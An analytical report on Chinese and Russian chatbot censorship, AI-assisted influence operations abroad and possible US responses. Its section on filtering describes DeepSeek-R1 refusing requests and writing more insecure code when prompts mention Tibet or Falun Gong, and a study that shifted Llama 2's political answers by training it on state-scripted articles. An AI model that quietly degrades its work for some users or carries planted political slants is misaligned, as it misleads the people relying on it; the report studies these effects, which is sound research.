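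The contrast between home and abroad is also only partial, because hundreds of millions of Chinese people use chatbots and Chinese officials use AI against Chinese people. The police-linked status reports that OpenAI found described work against critics inside China as well as against dissidents and politicians elsewhere. Beijing mainly restricts what chatbots may tell the public, and gives companies, laboratories and apparently police teams more freedom in their internal use.

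This is hypocrisy only if the government breaks a rule it professes. China professes a very clear one in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, in which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation, intervening in other countries' internal affairs". Russia endorsed a broader rule in 2015, when it joined China and four Central Asian states in proposing a code of conduct at the United Nations under which states would not use information technology to interfere in one another's internal affairs.

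China and Russia both say that they do not interfere in other countries' affairs. *China rejects Trump's election interference accusations as 'groundless'* (Ruffino, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after Trump accused China of meddling in the 2020 election, a Chinese spokesperson said that China had never interfered in US elections and had no interest in doing so. GDN Online's *China meddled in 2020 poll claims Trump* quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson appealing to "the principle of non-interference in internal affairs". The same week, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia had never interfered in other countries' affairs and expected nobody to interfere in Russia's, according to Sputnik's *Russia Rejects Accusations of Interference in Electoral Processes in US* (2026). On 2 November, the day before the midterms, RIA Novosti reported that Peskov had called the elections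 an internal American matter that Moscow was watching closely.

The police-linked reports are the strongest evidence against China. The plan against Sanae Takaichi proposed using fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents of Japan and send complaints to Japanese politicians. It also proposed using fake social media accounts to stir up anger about the cost of living. This is interference in another country's politics by any interpretation. AI's role is less certain because ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, although a Japanese art site listed some of the resulting cartoons as AI-generated.

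The data centre campaign is a weaker case, because a contractor for provincial governments probably ran it and Beijing may not have known. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes a reply to OpenAI's February findings: "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned." That may be true, but a government that endorses a rule still has to apply it to its own police.

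Whether Peskov's statement that Russia has never interfered is false depends on whether the attributions are correct. The sworn affidavit about the 2024 bot farm is much stronger evidence against it than the Burke Institute case, since OpenAI did not tie the institute to any state body. The celebrity deepfakes that Meduza described urged Americans for weeks not to vote for Democrats, which would plainly break the rule if the Kremlin was behind them. Either government could answer that the United States does the same, but that would be an excuse for breaking the rule rather than a denial.

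China's limits on AI at home are legitimate under its own principles, unlike its influence operations. Its initiative also asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty and obey local laws when they supply AI abroad, so Beijing can cite it when it makes companies filter their chatbots.

### Political control

The most detailed evidence of what Chinese censors care about comes from social media. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could remove them, and later checked which had disappeared. Across 85 topics, they found 87 sudden surges of discussion.

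Censors removed a larger share of posts than usual, by 27 percentage points on average, when a surge in posts concerned a protest or anything else likely to bring people together. They removed slightly less than usual when it concerned government policy or other news. Posts that attacked the government or its leaders were no more likely to be removed than other posts. But censors worked hard to remove a non-political rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, which had sent crowds out to buy salt.

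China's chatbot rules don't fit this finding very well. The national standard has companies test whether their models refuse forbidden questions, and Kimi K3 would not evaluate Xi Jinping at all. Yet someone who asks a chatbot about Xi is doing so in private and isn't organising anybody. If the authorities cared only about stopping people from organising, they could let the chatbot answer and wait to see whether people posted the result.

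A rival view, that the limits protect the regime's legitimacy, fits the rules better. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of Chinese media censorship, quotes an argument from earlier research that the Party "tends to ban news that directly threatens the legitimacy of the regime". An accurate account of the Tiananmen killings directly threatens that legitimacy even if only one person reads it.

The two views may be closer than they look. Social media censors can wait for a surge in posts before acting because posts are public. A million people could ask a chatbot the same question without seeing one another's questions, so a company has to decide in advance what its model may answer. Chinese regulators also worry about crowds, since they require services with "social mobilisation capabilities" to register. The social media data are also from 2011, before Xi took power and tightened censorship.

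A government can keep political control without a complete ban. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, divides Chinese censorship into three kinds. Fear is the threat of punishment, which falls mostly on journalists, activists and people with large followings. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach, as when a reader needs a VPN to open a blocked site. Flooding buries information under distracting material. Roberts compares friction and flooding to a tax, because people can still get the information but fewer will take the trouble. The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), an interview with her, presents friction and flooding as increasingly important.

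China's treatment of relay services looks a lot like friction. Police detained at least one operator, but most relays apparently stayed open. Relays became riskier to run, which should make them harder to find and more expensive to use.

Flooding also helps explain why officials would want AI for themselves. Roberts cites an estimate that Chinese government workers post about 448 million distracting comments a year under false names, mostly to cheer for the government and mostly around crises. An organisation that writes this much has an obvious use for a text generator, and it may use the same methods abroad. The plan against Takaichi included stirring up Japanese anger about American tariffs to draw attention to relations with the United States and away from those with China. It didn't work very well, and when OpenAI looked in late November 2025, the most popular of the campaign's YouTube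 videos that it found had four views.

Russia may practise a quieter kind of control. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that many modern authoritarian rulers survive by convincing the public that they are competent, and use much less terror than their predecessors. Among authoritarian leaders who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62 per cent had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of their counterparts who took power in the 2000s. They say a well-educated minority sees through the propaganda, and the ruler quietly tries to buy off or censor that minority.

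A ruler like this would avoid a conspicuous ban on ChatGPT and prefer dull measures, such as state support for favoured developers and a test that few people have heard of. Russia's AI law fits that description. But in Project Syndicate's *Sergei Guriev Says More…*, Guriev says that Putin abandoned this approach after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and turned to fear, comprehensive censorship and crude repression. (He says Xi, by contrast, uses information technology to aim repression more precisely.) If Guriev is right about Putin, Russia should have become keener to ban foreign models, so its retreat in June 2026 needs another explanation.

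### Unequal exposure

The same propaganda may strengthen an autocracy and weaken a democracy. In *Information Attacks on Democracies*, Farrell and Schneier (2018) explain this with a distinction between common and contested political knowledge, which they take from their longer paper, *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018). Common political knowledge is what nearly everyone in a society accepts, such as who the rulers are or how officials count votes. Contested political knowledge is what people disagree about, such as tax policy.

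A democracy needs agreement about how elections work and who the parties are, but it benefits from disagreement about policy and can tolerate uncertainty about who will win the next election. An autocracy needs everyone to know who is in charge, but is safer if people don't know how many others dislike the ruler or which rivals have support. Farrell and Schneier give the example of Tunisia before the Arab Spring, where the government required everyone to support it in public. Its critics couldn't tell how many of them there were until they found one another on Facebook. They could then organise quickly when an incident set off a protest.

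Large numbers of fake personas make it harder for an opposition in Russia to tell who its allies are, while in the United States they can make people doubt whether elections are honest and whether the people they argue with are real.

If that is what operators have in mind, they should attack things that Americans agree on and mostly leave ordinary policy disputes alone. Storm-1516's video of someone tearing up ballots fits that prediction, and so does Iran's reported aim of undermining faith in elections. The data centre campaign doesn't fit, because it took one side in a real dispute and linked to real news. The accusations against James Talarico and Sherrod Brown also look like ordinary attempts to make a candidate lose. Farrell and Schneier could reply that fake Americans damage any debate they join by making it harder to know who is taking part. That reply is reasonable, but it would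 make almost every covert operation count as evidence for the theory.

The theory explains the limits at home better. Farrell and Schneier argue that one danger to an autocracy is outside information showing that the government manipulates what its citizens know. A candid answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown would show this, even in a private chat. Their account therefore explains the filters on chatbots, which a concern about crowds alone does not. It explains less about Russia, where the government decided not to ban foreign models.

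The theory describes who is vulnerable, but doesn't show that anyone in Moscow or Beijing reasons this way. It is compatible with the lack of evidence that foreign AI content has changed American votes, since believing that a democracy is vulnerable is enough reason for operators to try to influence it.

### Foreign models and cyber sovereignty

The Chinese government justifies its internet controls with "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state has the right to govern the internet within its borders as it governs its territory. Xi Jinping set out this idea at a conference in Wuzhen in December 2015, saying that every country could choose how to develop and regulate the internet and that none should interfere in another's affairs. On this view, a foreign chatbot that ignores Chinese law intrudes on China's sovereignty, and the state can block it just as it can stop an unlicensed broadcaster.

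Russian officials make a more cultural argument. In November 2023, Vladimir Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that Western models were biased and ignored Russian culture, and that letting foreign systems dominate in Russia would be dangerous. The presidential decree that supplies the list for the AI values test also names the United States and other unfriendly states among the threats to Russia's traditional values.

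These governments have a serious argument for limiting access to foreign models, whatever their other motives. A model's developer has a lot of influence over how it describes a war or a historical figure, and its host can read users' questions and switch it off. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, makes the same argument about Russian models. It warns foreign governments that relying on them could give Moscow influence even if nobody has hidden anything malicious in them, because Russian law gives the state extensive surveillance powers and customers come to depend on updates and technical support. If that is a good reason for other countries to be careful with Russian models such as GigaChat, it also justifies Russian caution about ChatGPT.

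China blocks foreign models, but it also holds Chinese models such as Doubao and DeepSeek to detailed political rules. A government that mainly feared foreign influence would be fairly relaxed about what its own companies' models said. The rules could partly reflect the fact that Chinese models also learn from foreign text, but it is hard to describe a Chinese company's refusal to discuss something the Chinese army did in Beijing as protection from foreigners.

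Russia fits this explanation even less well. According to Pepeliaev Group, a Russian law firm, the Russian state or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must control more than half the votes in a company that wants official status for its model. But Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the government dropped a requirement that such models be trained only on Russian data. A Russian company can therefore build on a model that Alibaba trained in China. Perhaps officials worry about American influence but not Chinese influence, in which case the policy depends more on who Russia's allies are than on a principle of sovereignty.

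### Industrial policy and data security

Blocking foreign services also protects domestic companies from competition, whether or not that was the intent. Roberts notes that in 2016 the US Trade Representative listed the Great Firewall as a trade barrier. The firewall lets Chinese chatbot companies serve a market of hundreds of millions of people without competing with ChatGPT. The government wants that market to grow. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

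The Chinese government openly gives data security as a reason for caution about relays. The Ministry of State Security warned about data and malicious code rather than forbidden political answers. The ministry might not want to advertise that relays provide uncensored chatbots, but the danger to data is real. If Anthropic's account is right, even police and military users who chose Chinese models had some of their files sent to the United States.

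In Russia the economic motive is much easier to document. *Russia adopted its first AI law*, from the Association of European Businesses, lists the law's three official aims: state support for research and development, safety and technological independence, and making Russian AI more competitive abroad. The law firm Denuo expected the "sovereign" and "national" labels to give developers access to the public sector and regulated industries. Sber and Yandex are likely to benefit. According to Meduza, a source told the business news outlet RBC that Sber's model met the criteria for a sovereign model and Yandex's for a national one.

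Commercial interests also explain the retreat from a ban. Businesses complained that the first draft would raise their costs, delay new products, push development into other countries and cut Russians off from advanced technology. They pointed out that no existing Russian model would qualify, because all used foreign components or open datasets. Experts told Izvestia that many Russian services ran on open foreign models such as DeepSeek, so a ban would have shut down working products. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that businesses would keep the right to choose the technology that suited them best.

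Industrial policy can't explain political filters, though. Training a chatbot to avoid questions costs money and makes the product worse, so a ministry that wanted only to help Alibaba wouldn't require the filters.

### Fraud, deepfakes and children

Some of these rules are ordinary regulation. People everywhere, including in China, want protection from fraud, faked videos and chatbots that harm children. Roberts reports that Chinese citizens support rules against spam, false information, pornography and rumours online, although they largely oppose censorship of their own communication. Article 1 of China's 2023 Measures combines such aims with political ones. It says the rules exist to promote the healthy development of generative AI, to safeguard national security and the public interest, and to protect people's lawful rights.

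China does act on the ordinary aims through its security standard, its labelling rules and this year's enforcement campaign, which all cover plenty of material unrelated to politics. But censors have long treated removing such material and removing political speech as parts of one job. In the 2011 data, the only subjects they removed at a steadily high rate, whether or not discussion was surging, were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves.

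The Russian law is a surprisingly poor example of consumer protection. In March 2026 the draft required labels on AI content, created liability for deepfakes and limited the use of foreign models in medicine, public administration and critical infrastructure, according to the Russian news site www1.ru (2026). It also had rules for users. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, a critical account of the draft, says these would have banned people from bypassing a model's built-in controls.

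www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that by June the drafters had dropped the labels and postponed the liability rules. They kept the values test and the help for large developers. A government mainly worried about deepfakes would have done the opposite. Kuteynikov and Popovets similarly think the law Putin signed does less to manage AI's risks than to support and control the companies that build large models.

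### Perhaps nobody planned it

King and colleagues warn against treating a government as a single actor, as all of these explanations do, because Chinese agencies, leaders and levels of government can have conflicting aims. They give the example of Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner who had the central government's support. Censors still removed every post backing him on a local website, probably because he had organised people before.

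AI policy shows similar splits. The Ministry of State Security warned the public about relays to foreign models, while a local state security bureau was writing its own manual on using Claude. A provincial contractor with a quota of posts has no reason to consult the regulator that approves chatbots, and the regulator may never have heard of the contractor. In Russia, Kuteynikov and Popovets thought the first draft of the AI law read as if several interest groups had each written a part. Rybar had a list of services it could offer to unnamed clients, which suggests some Russian operators are looking for business as well as following orders.

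OpenAI takes a broader view in its *June 2026 Threat Report*, which warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", meaning the use of AI for surveillance, censorship and control over people's lives. That describes what many Chinese offices do with AI, but the published cases don't show anyone coordinating the propaganda abroad with the chatbot rules at home. The lack of a plan is hard to prove, since documents that revealed one would be secret. Still, no such document has leaked, and the simpler explanation is that different officials used whatever tools they could get to solve different problems.

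### How well each explanation fits

The table compares the explanations with four facts about the two countries. "Partly" means the explanation accounts for some of the fact but leaves out something important.

| Explanation | China promotes chatbots but filters them | Chinese authorities act against some relays | Russia dropped its ban on foreign models | China's Measures exempt services for foreigners |
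|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political control | Yes | Partly: relays avoid the filters, but most remain open | No | Yes |
| Unequal exposure | Yes | Partly, for the same reason | No | Yes |
| Fear of foreign influence | Partly: it explains the promotion of Chinese models, but not most of the filters | Yes | No | Neither way |
| Industrial policy and data security | Partly: it explains the promotion, but not the political filters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
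| Ordinary regulation | Partly: it explains filters for fraud or sexual content | Partly: some relays cheat their customers | Neither way | Yes |

The exemption for foreigners is almost no help in choosing between these explanations. Consumer law in most countries covers the people who live there, so nearly any motive would produce the same clause. The political filters and Russia's reversal are much more informative because each rules out at least one explanation.

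### The verdict on China

Political control is the best explanation for China's rules on what chatbots may say. No other explanation accounts for a standard that tests both whether a model refuses political questions and whether it refuses too many. The second test makes sense for a government that wants people to use AI heavily and to hear an acceptable version of Chinese politics when they do. Farrell and Schneier's theory adds a plausible reason why private answers matter, but there is no direct evidence that Chinese officials think this way.

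Control over answers doesn't fully explain these limits, however. When Apple wanted to launch its AI features in China, regulators made it use Alibaba's model. If they had cared only about forbidden answers, they could have let Apple bring its own model and filter it to the same standard. That they insisted on a Chinese model suggests that industrial policy, distrust of foreign companies or both also mattered, though a domestic supplier is also easier to supervise. Data security and trade seem to explain the action against relays at least as well as censorship does.

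Chinese offices already wrote propaganda and harassed critics before generative AI, and the new tools made that work cheaper, so the operations abroad probably don't need a special explanation.

### The verdict on Russia

Industrial policy best explains Russia's AI law. The government removed the parts that would have hurt businesses, including the ban, and kept the parts that help a few large Russian developers.

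Russia's retreat from a ban is weaker evidence against political control than it first appears. The leading American companies already refuse to serve users in Russia, so a ban would have added fairly little to existing restrictions. It would mainly have hurt Russian companies whose products run on Chinese models.

In Russia, too, the state's help for developers is hard to separate from its control over them. The four leading developers all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets, and Yandex and T-Bank have both passed to owners the government finds acceptable. Officials who can put pressure on a company's owners have less need for a public list of forbidden questions. The state also controls information in cruder ways unrelated to AI, by restricting platforms and shutting down the mobile internet.

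This conclusion could change quickly. If the unfinished values test proved strict, and schools and offices were allowed to use only models that passed it, Russia's system would look much more like China's.

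## Do the limits at home work, and what do they cost?

China's limits on chatbots probably keep most people away from uncensored political content, partly because few people look for it. Companies have to do a lot of testing to comply, and the limits make their models worse on political subjects, but the models are still competitive worldwide. There is little evidence that the limits hamper operations abroad. Russia had not finished designing its values test by October 2026, so most of what researchers know about such limits is about China.

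### The dictator's dilemma

The dictator's dilemma is that an authoritarian government that wants a productive economy needs people to have good information technology, but they can use the same technology to learn things the government doesn't want them to know. A model that can debug code can also explain what happened at Tiananmen Square. China tries to filter out explanations like that while keeping abilities like debugging.

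In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Truex describes the hope that, because chatbots are hard to censor, they will undermine dictatorships, and the opposite fear that AI will give rulers nearly total control. Which view is closer to the truth depends partly on how much people want the answers their governments forbid.

### Free access for Beijing students

The best evidence on that predates ChatGPT. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in November 2015. Of these, 331 already used tools to get past the Great Firewall. The researchers randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups.

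| Group | Students | Free access | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

Students with access got 18 months' free use of a fast circumvention service that normally cost $25 a month. For the first two months of the encouragement, students received newsletters about foreign news sites. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 for each of four quizzes, whose answers were in The New York Times' Chinese edition. The researchers logged visits to foreign sites through the service. In April 2017, 1,372 students completed the final survey.

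Access alone changed very little. Only 55 per cent of the access-only group activated the service, while 86 per cent of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video site activated it within a week. Active users of the service spent about half their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news.

The newsletters also had little effect, but the quizzes had a larger one. Students with both access and encouragement spent 5.6 minutes a week on the Times' Chinese site while the quizzes were running, and many kept reading afterwards. By the end they knew more about censored events, and their trust in the central government was 21 per cent lower than that of students who hadn't been reading foreign news. They were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to report joining protests.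 About 23 per cent paid to keep the service.

Fear probably doesn't explain the low demand, because a $2.50 prize was enough to get students to read foreign news. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how much they could learn from it. But after the students read it, their forecasts for American economic growth moved further from the true figure.

The participants were mostly students at an elite university, so other Chinese people might react differently. The information also spread slowly. When a student learned about a censored event from foreign news, their roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang's simulation suggests that China's censorship could survive if many more students got free access, but might come under serious pressure if all of them were also encouraged to use it.

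### Would an uncensored chatbot be different?

A chatbot answers questions the user already has. If few students read about censored events when they could do so for free, presumably few would ask a chatbot about them.

But a chatbot can also mention something the user didn't ask about. If a student asked for a short history of China's leaders in the 1980s, a good answer would explain that Zhao Ziyang lost his post as head of the Communist Party in 1989 after opposing the use of force against protesters. The student would learn a censored fact without looking for it. The quizzes worked similarly, by giving students another reason to look.

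On the other hand, access alone had little effect, even though active users in the access-only group spent more than 17 minutes a day on Google's services, where they could also have come across censored facts by accident. A chatbot's answer may be harder to ignore than a list of links, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. But it does suggest that a filter can keep most people uninformed even if it lets some censored information through.

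Estimates of how many people get past the national filter are old. Chen and Yang cite about 3 per cent of internet users in 2010 and 5 per cent of urban residents in 2015. At the elite university in their study, the share was 22 per cent. Demand for American coding models may have raised these numbers, but someone who uses a relay to fix software isn't necessarily reading about politics.

People who do reach an American chatbot may still get some of the Chinese government's view. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in a large open training dataset closely matched news that the state had scripted or promoted. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese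 than in English.

To test whether such text could cause the difference, the researchers trained a version of Llama 2 on additional documents. After it had trained on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. This was a small, old model with little Chinese in its original training data, so the effect on a leading model could be much weaker. Still, China's control of its media seems to influence chatbots that its regulators have no authority over.

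### Surveillance can help AI companies

Political control can also help a country's AI industry. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of unrest across China with government contracts for facial recognition. Local unrest led to more purchases of the technology, and those purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also became more innovative, according to MIT News.

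One reason may be access to data. David Yang, who worked on both this study and the Beijing experiment, explains in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that a company can use police video to improve its facial recognition system and then sell it to shops that want to recognise returning customers.

This is much better evidence about cameras than about chatbots, because a person's face looks much the same whether or not they support the government, but what they write online may not be what they think.

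### Censored text makes a worse censor

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University and one of Waight's co-authors, argues that repression weakens the AI a government uses for repression. People who fear punishment avoid saying what they think, and censors delete much of what they do say. This leaves the government short of examples for teaching a model to recognise dissent. In an experiment using data on Chinese censorship, he found that a model became less accurate at censoring as existing censorship increased, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

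More data from the same censored source hardly improved accuracy. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) reports that accuracy improved significantly when the model was also trained on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China blocks. Censors therefore benefit from having access to the uncensored discussion that they block the public from seeing.

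The problem may be smaller now. A modern language model is trained on a great deal of uncensored text before it is used to censor, so it may recognise criticism that rarely appears on Chinese platforms. It would still have difficulty detecting new slang that people invent to evade censorship.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes another difficulty, which it calls the calibration dilemma. A system that flags too many people punishes and angers innocent people, while one that flags too few misses real opponents. Suppose a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It will probably catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

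As they argue, better AI can't remove this trade-off, but it can make it much less severe. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the same system would flag about 100 innocent people, few enough for the police to check by hand. Their stronger arguments are that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and that local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors.

### What filtering does to answers and code

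Filtering makes Chinese models worse at answering political questions. Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of 145 sensitive questions and Western models refused 0 to 3 per cent in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

The limits can also affect a model's answers when it doesn't refuse. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 rarely refused outright when researchers used it through the company's official API. But its reasoning and final answer often differed on sensitive subjects, especially when a question mentioned the Chinese government or called on people to act. The answers also used more of the language of official outlets such as the *People's Daily*.

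The damage may be smaller for foreign users. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries about political figures in six languages. They found some censorship in all three groups, but companies mostly tailored it to their domestic audience.

A filter can also block harmless questions. Suppose people ask a chatbot 10,000 questions about Chinese politics and history, 500 of which it should refuse under the national standard. If it barely passes both of the standard's refusal tests, it will correctly refuse 475 of those 500 and wrongly refuse 475 of the other 9,500, so half of its refusals will be mistakes.

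Some evidence suggests that political training also affects unrelated work. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test in which the American security company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code and sometimes added an irrelevant detail about the customer. The share of code with serious security flaws rose from 19 per cent without such details to 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program.

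CrowdStrike ran the model without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from the model itself. CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have led to the bad code by teaching the model to associate certain groups with bad things, but it didn't test this explanation. The Tibet result was close to the largest increase among 121 combinations of details, and the model dates from January 2025. Most programmers never mention Tibet when asking for code, so the effect on ordinary work is probably small.

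### The cost of compliance

Companies also have to pay for the tests. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that regulators expected companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. If writing and checking each question took three minutes, 70,000 would take 3,500 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Alibaba could easily afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a start-up with ten employees. A company could save most of that time by having a model write the questions.

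Companies' compliance work continues after launch. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes press reports that companies are supposed to update their lists of sensitive keywords every week. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* describes an industry of agencies that coach companies through the government's test.

The rules haven't stopped many companies from launching products. CEIAS reports that 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. Those figures leave out anyone who gave up, and they can't show how many products would exist without the rules.

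### Why Chinese models are strong anyway

Censorship has not kept Chinese AI models from competing with Western ones. In 2023, when Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie with only pre-recorded demonstrations, observers predicted that censorship would hold Chinese models back. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how DeepSeek and others proved them wrong. By July 2026, according to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), Chinese systems were beating the most advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models on some benchmarks.

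One reason is that most valuable uses of AI have little to do with Chinese politics. A model can refuse every question about Xi Jinping and still be excellent at mathematics. Another reason is that Chinese companies don't have to rely on Chinese data. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) attribute the low cost of training Chinese open-weight models partly to distillation. Chinese companies that distil American models get back some of the information that censorship removes at home, much as Eddie Yang's censorship model improved when it was trained on data from Twitter.

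Filtering may even bring Beijing some benefit abroad. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, based on tests of models from ten companies, concludes that people who adopt Chinese chatbots see more of China's official narratives.

Chinese models might be even better without filtering, but other constraints seem to matter more. Russian developers have so far faced much less detailed rules on what their models may say, yet Kuteynikov and Popovets note that Russian models don't appear on international leaderboards. The cause is more likely a shortage of advanced chips than a values test, since Russia doesn't have one yet.

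### Do the limits hamper operations abroad?

There are a few signs that living behind a national filter leads operators to write odd English and misunderstand Americans. The "American Observer" channel used faulty English, and the Uncle Spam operators asked when to post. But operators can get fluent English from an American model, and those behind the data centre campaign knew more about electricity auctions than most Americans do.

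Their choice of subject may be more revealing, since someone who spent a lot of time on American social media would probably not expect #capacityauction to catch on. Isolation could also explain why Chinese campaigns against Americans have generally done worse than the best-known Russian ones, since China has blocked American platforms for much longer than Russia has. But Storm-1516 also had websites, paid performers and Russian state media to spread its stories, so the comparison can't show that isolation made the difference.

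A Chinese model could also make an account posing as a Texan sound like a Chinese official, if the model's output slips into the language of the *People's Daily*. An operator would have to watch for this when writing about Taiwan or Xinjiang, but it is much less likely to affect a comment about American electricity bills.

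## How can the United States respond without imposing similar limits?

The United States can expose foreign operations, prosecute the people it can reach and warn voters without restricting what Americans may read or ask a chatbot. AI companies can ban the operators' accounts. These measures won't stop a determined state, but stricter ones, such as banning deceptive content or checking every user's identity, would mostly restrict Americans. Since 2025 the federal government has dismantled the main offices that tracked foreign influence, partly on free-speech grounds. The government has also run covert influence campaigns itself.

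### The right to receive foreign propaganda

In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold back "communist political propaganda" mailed from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American pamphlet publisher, sued after the Post Office detained his copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law. The Court thought that people such as schoolteachers might be afraid to tell the government they wanted communist literature, even by returning a card.

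The First Amendment right the Court recognised in Lamont belongs to the reader. In 2020 the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a troll farm in St Petersburg can't claim a constitutional right to post on X. But Congress would have great difficulty making it illegal for Americans to read or repeat the troll farm's posts.

The government has more freedom to tell readers where something came from than to restrict access to it. In Meese v. Keene (1987), the Supreme Court allowed it to keep classifying three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain as "political propaganda" because Americans could still watch them.

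### Account bans and public reports

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic can ban any user they choose. A ban slows an influence operation somewhat, and a public report helps other companies and researchers look for it.

OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) shows what bans and publicity can each achieve. OpenAI exposed this Russian operation in October 2024. The ban clearly didn't stop the operators, who came back with new accounts and the same fake news outlets, and had ChatGPT write prompts that they apparently gave to other companies' video models. But the publicity led outside researchers to look into the operation's supposed partnerships with British websites, which had been the main reason for OpenAI's Category Three rating. The operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add their material without the owners' knowledge.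 OpenAI lowered the operation, whose main X account had 172 followers, to Category Two.

Replacing an account can be easy. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh, with no known link to a government, who went through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. The company expected the person to try again, so it based its detection on the operation's behaviour.

The main objection is that bans push operators towards models that nobody monitors. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. Companies also choose which cases to publish and may have a stake in them, as OpenAI did in the data centre campaign. Even so, their reports provide much of the public evidence about how states use AI, and place very little burden on ordinary users.

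### Indictments, seizures and sanctions

Prosecutors can disrupt an influence operation most when part of it is in the United States. In September 2024 the Justice Department charged two RT employees over a scheme that secretly sent nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee, which published videos by right-leaning American commentators. The company closed within days. The defendants were in Russia, which doesn't extradite its citizens, so they will probably never stand trial.

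Sanctions seem to have less effect on operators who keep their money and servers in Russia. The Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow think tank, in December 2024, but CopyCop still added at least 200 sites the next year. It might have added more without the sanctions.

The government has since narrowed its use of criminal charges. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register. The Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), a memo that Attorney General Pam Bondi issued on her first day, limits criminal charges under this act and a related law to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage", according to the passage that FARA.us quotes. Other cases should lead to civil enforcement and public guidance. Secretly paying for political videos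 isn't much like traditional espionage, so prosecutors might not bring the main charge in the RT case today, though they could still charge money laundering.

### The offices that warned voters

In the same memo, Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had investigated covert campaigns by China, Russia and others. She said this would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of "further weaponization". Barnes reported in the New York Times that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency shut down its election-defence work around the same time.

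Next, in August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that other intelligence offices would absorb the core functions of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, an article by critics of the decision, says the law doesn't allow the center to close formally until 2028. In practice it is gone, and The Washington Times (2026) lists it among the centers that Gabbard eliminated.

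ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gives two reasons. It says the center duplicated the work of other offices, and that the previous administration used it and its predecessors "to justify the suppression of free speech". Its main example dates from October 2020, when Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. According to ODNI, one of the center's predecessors had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to the story.

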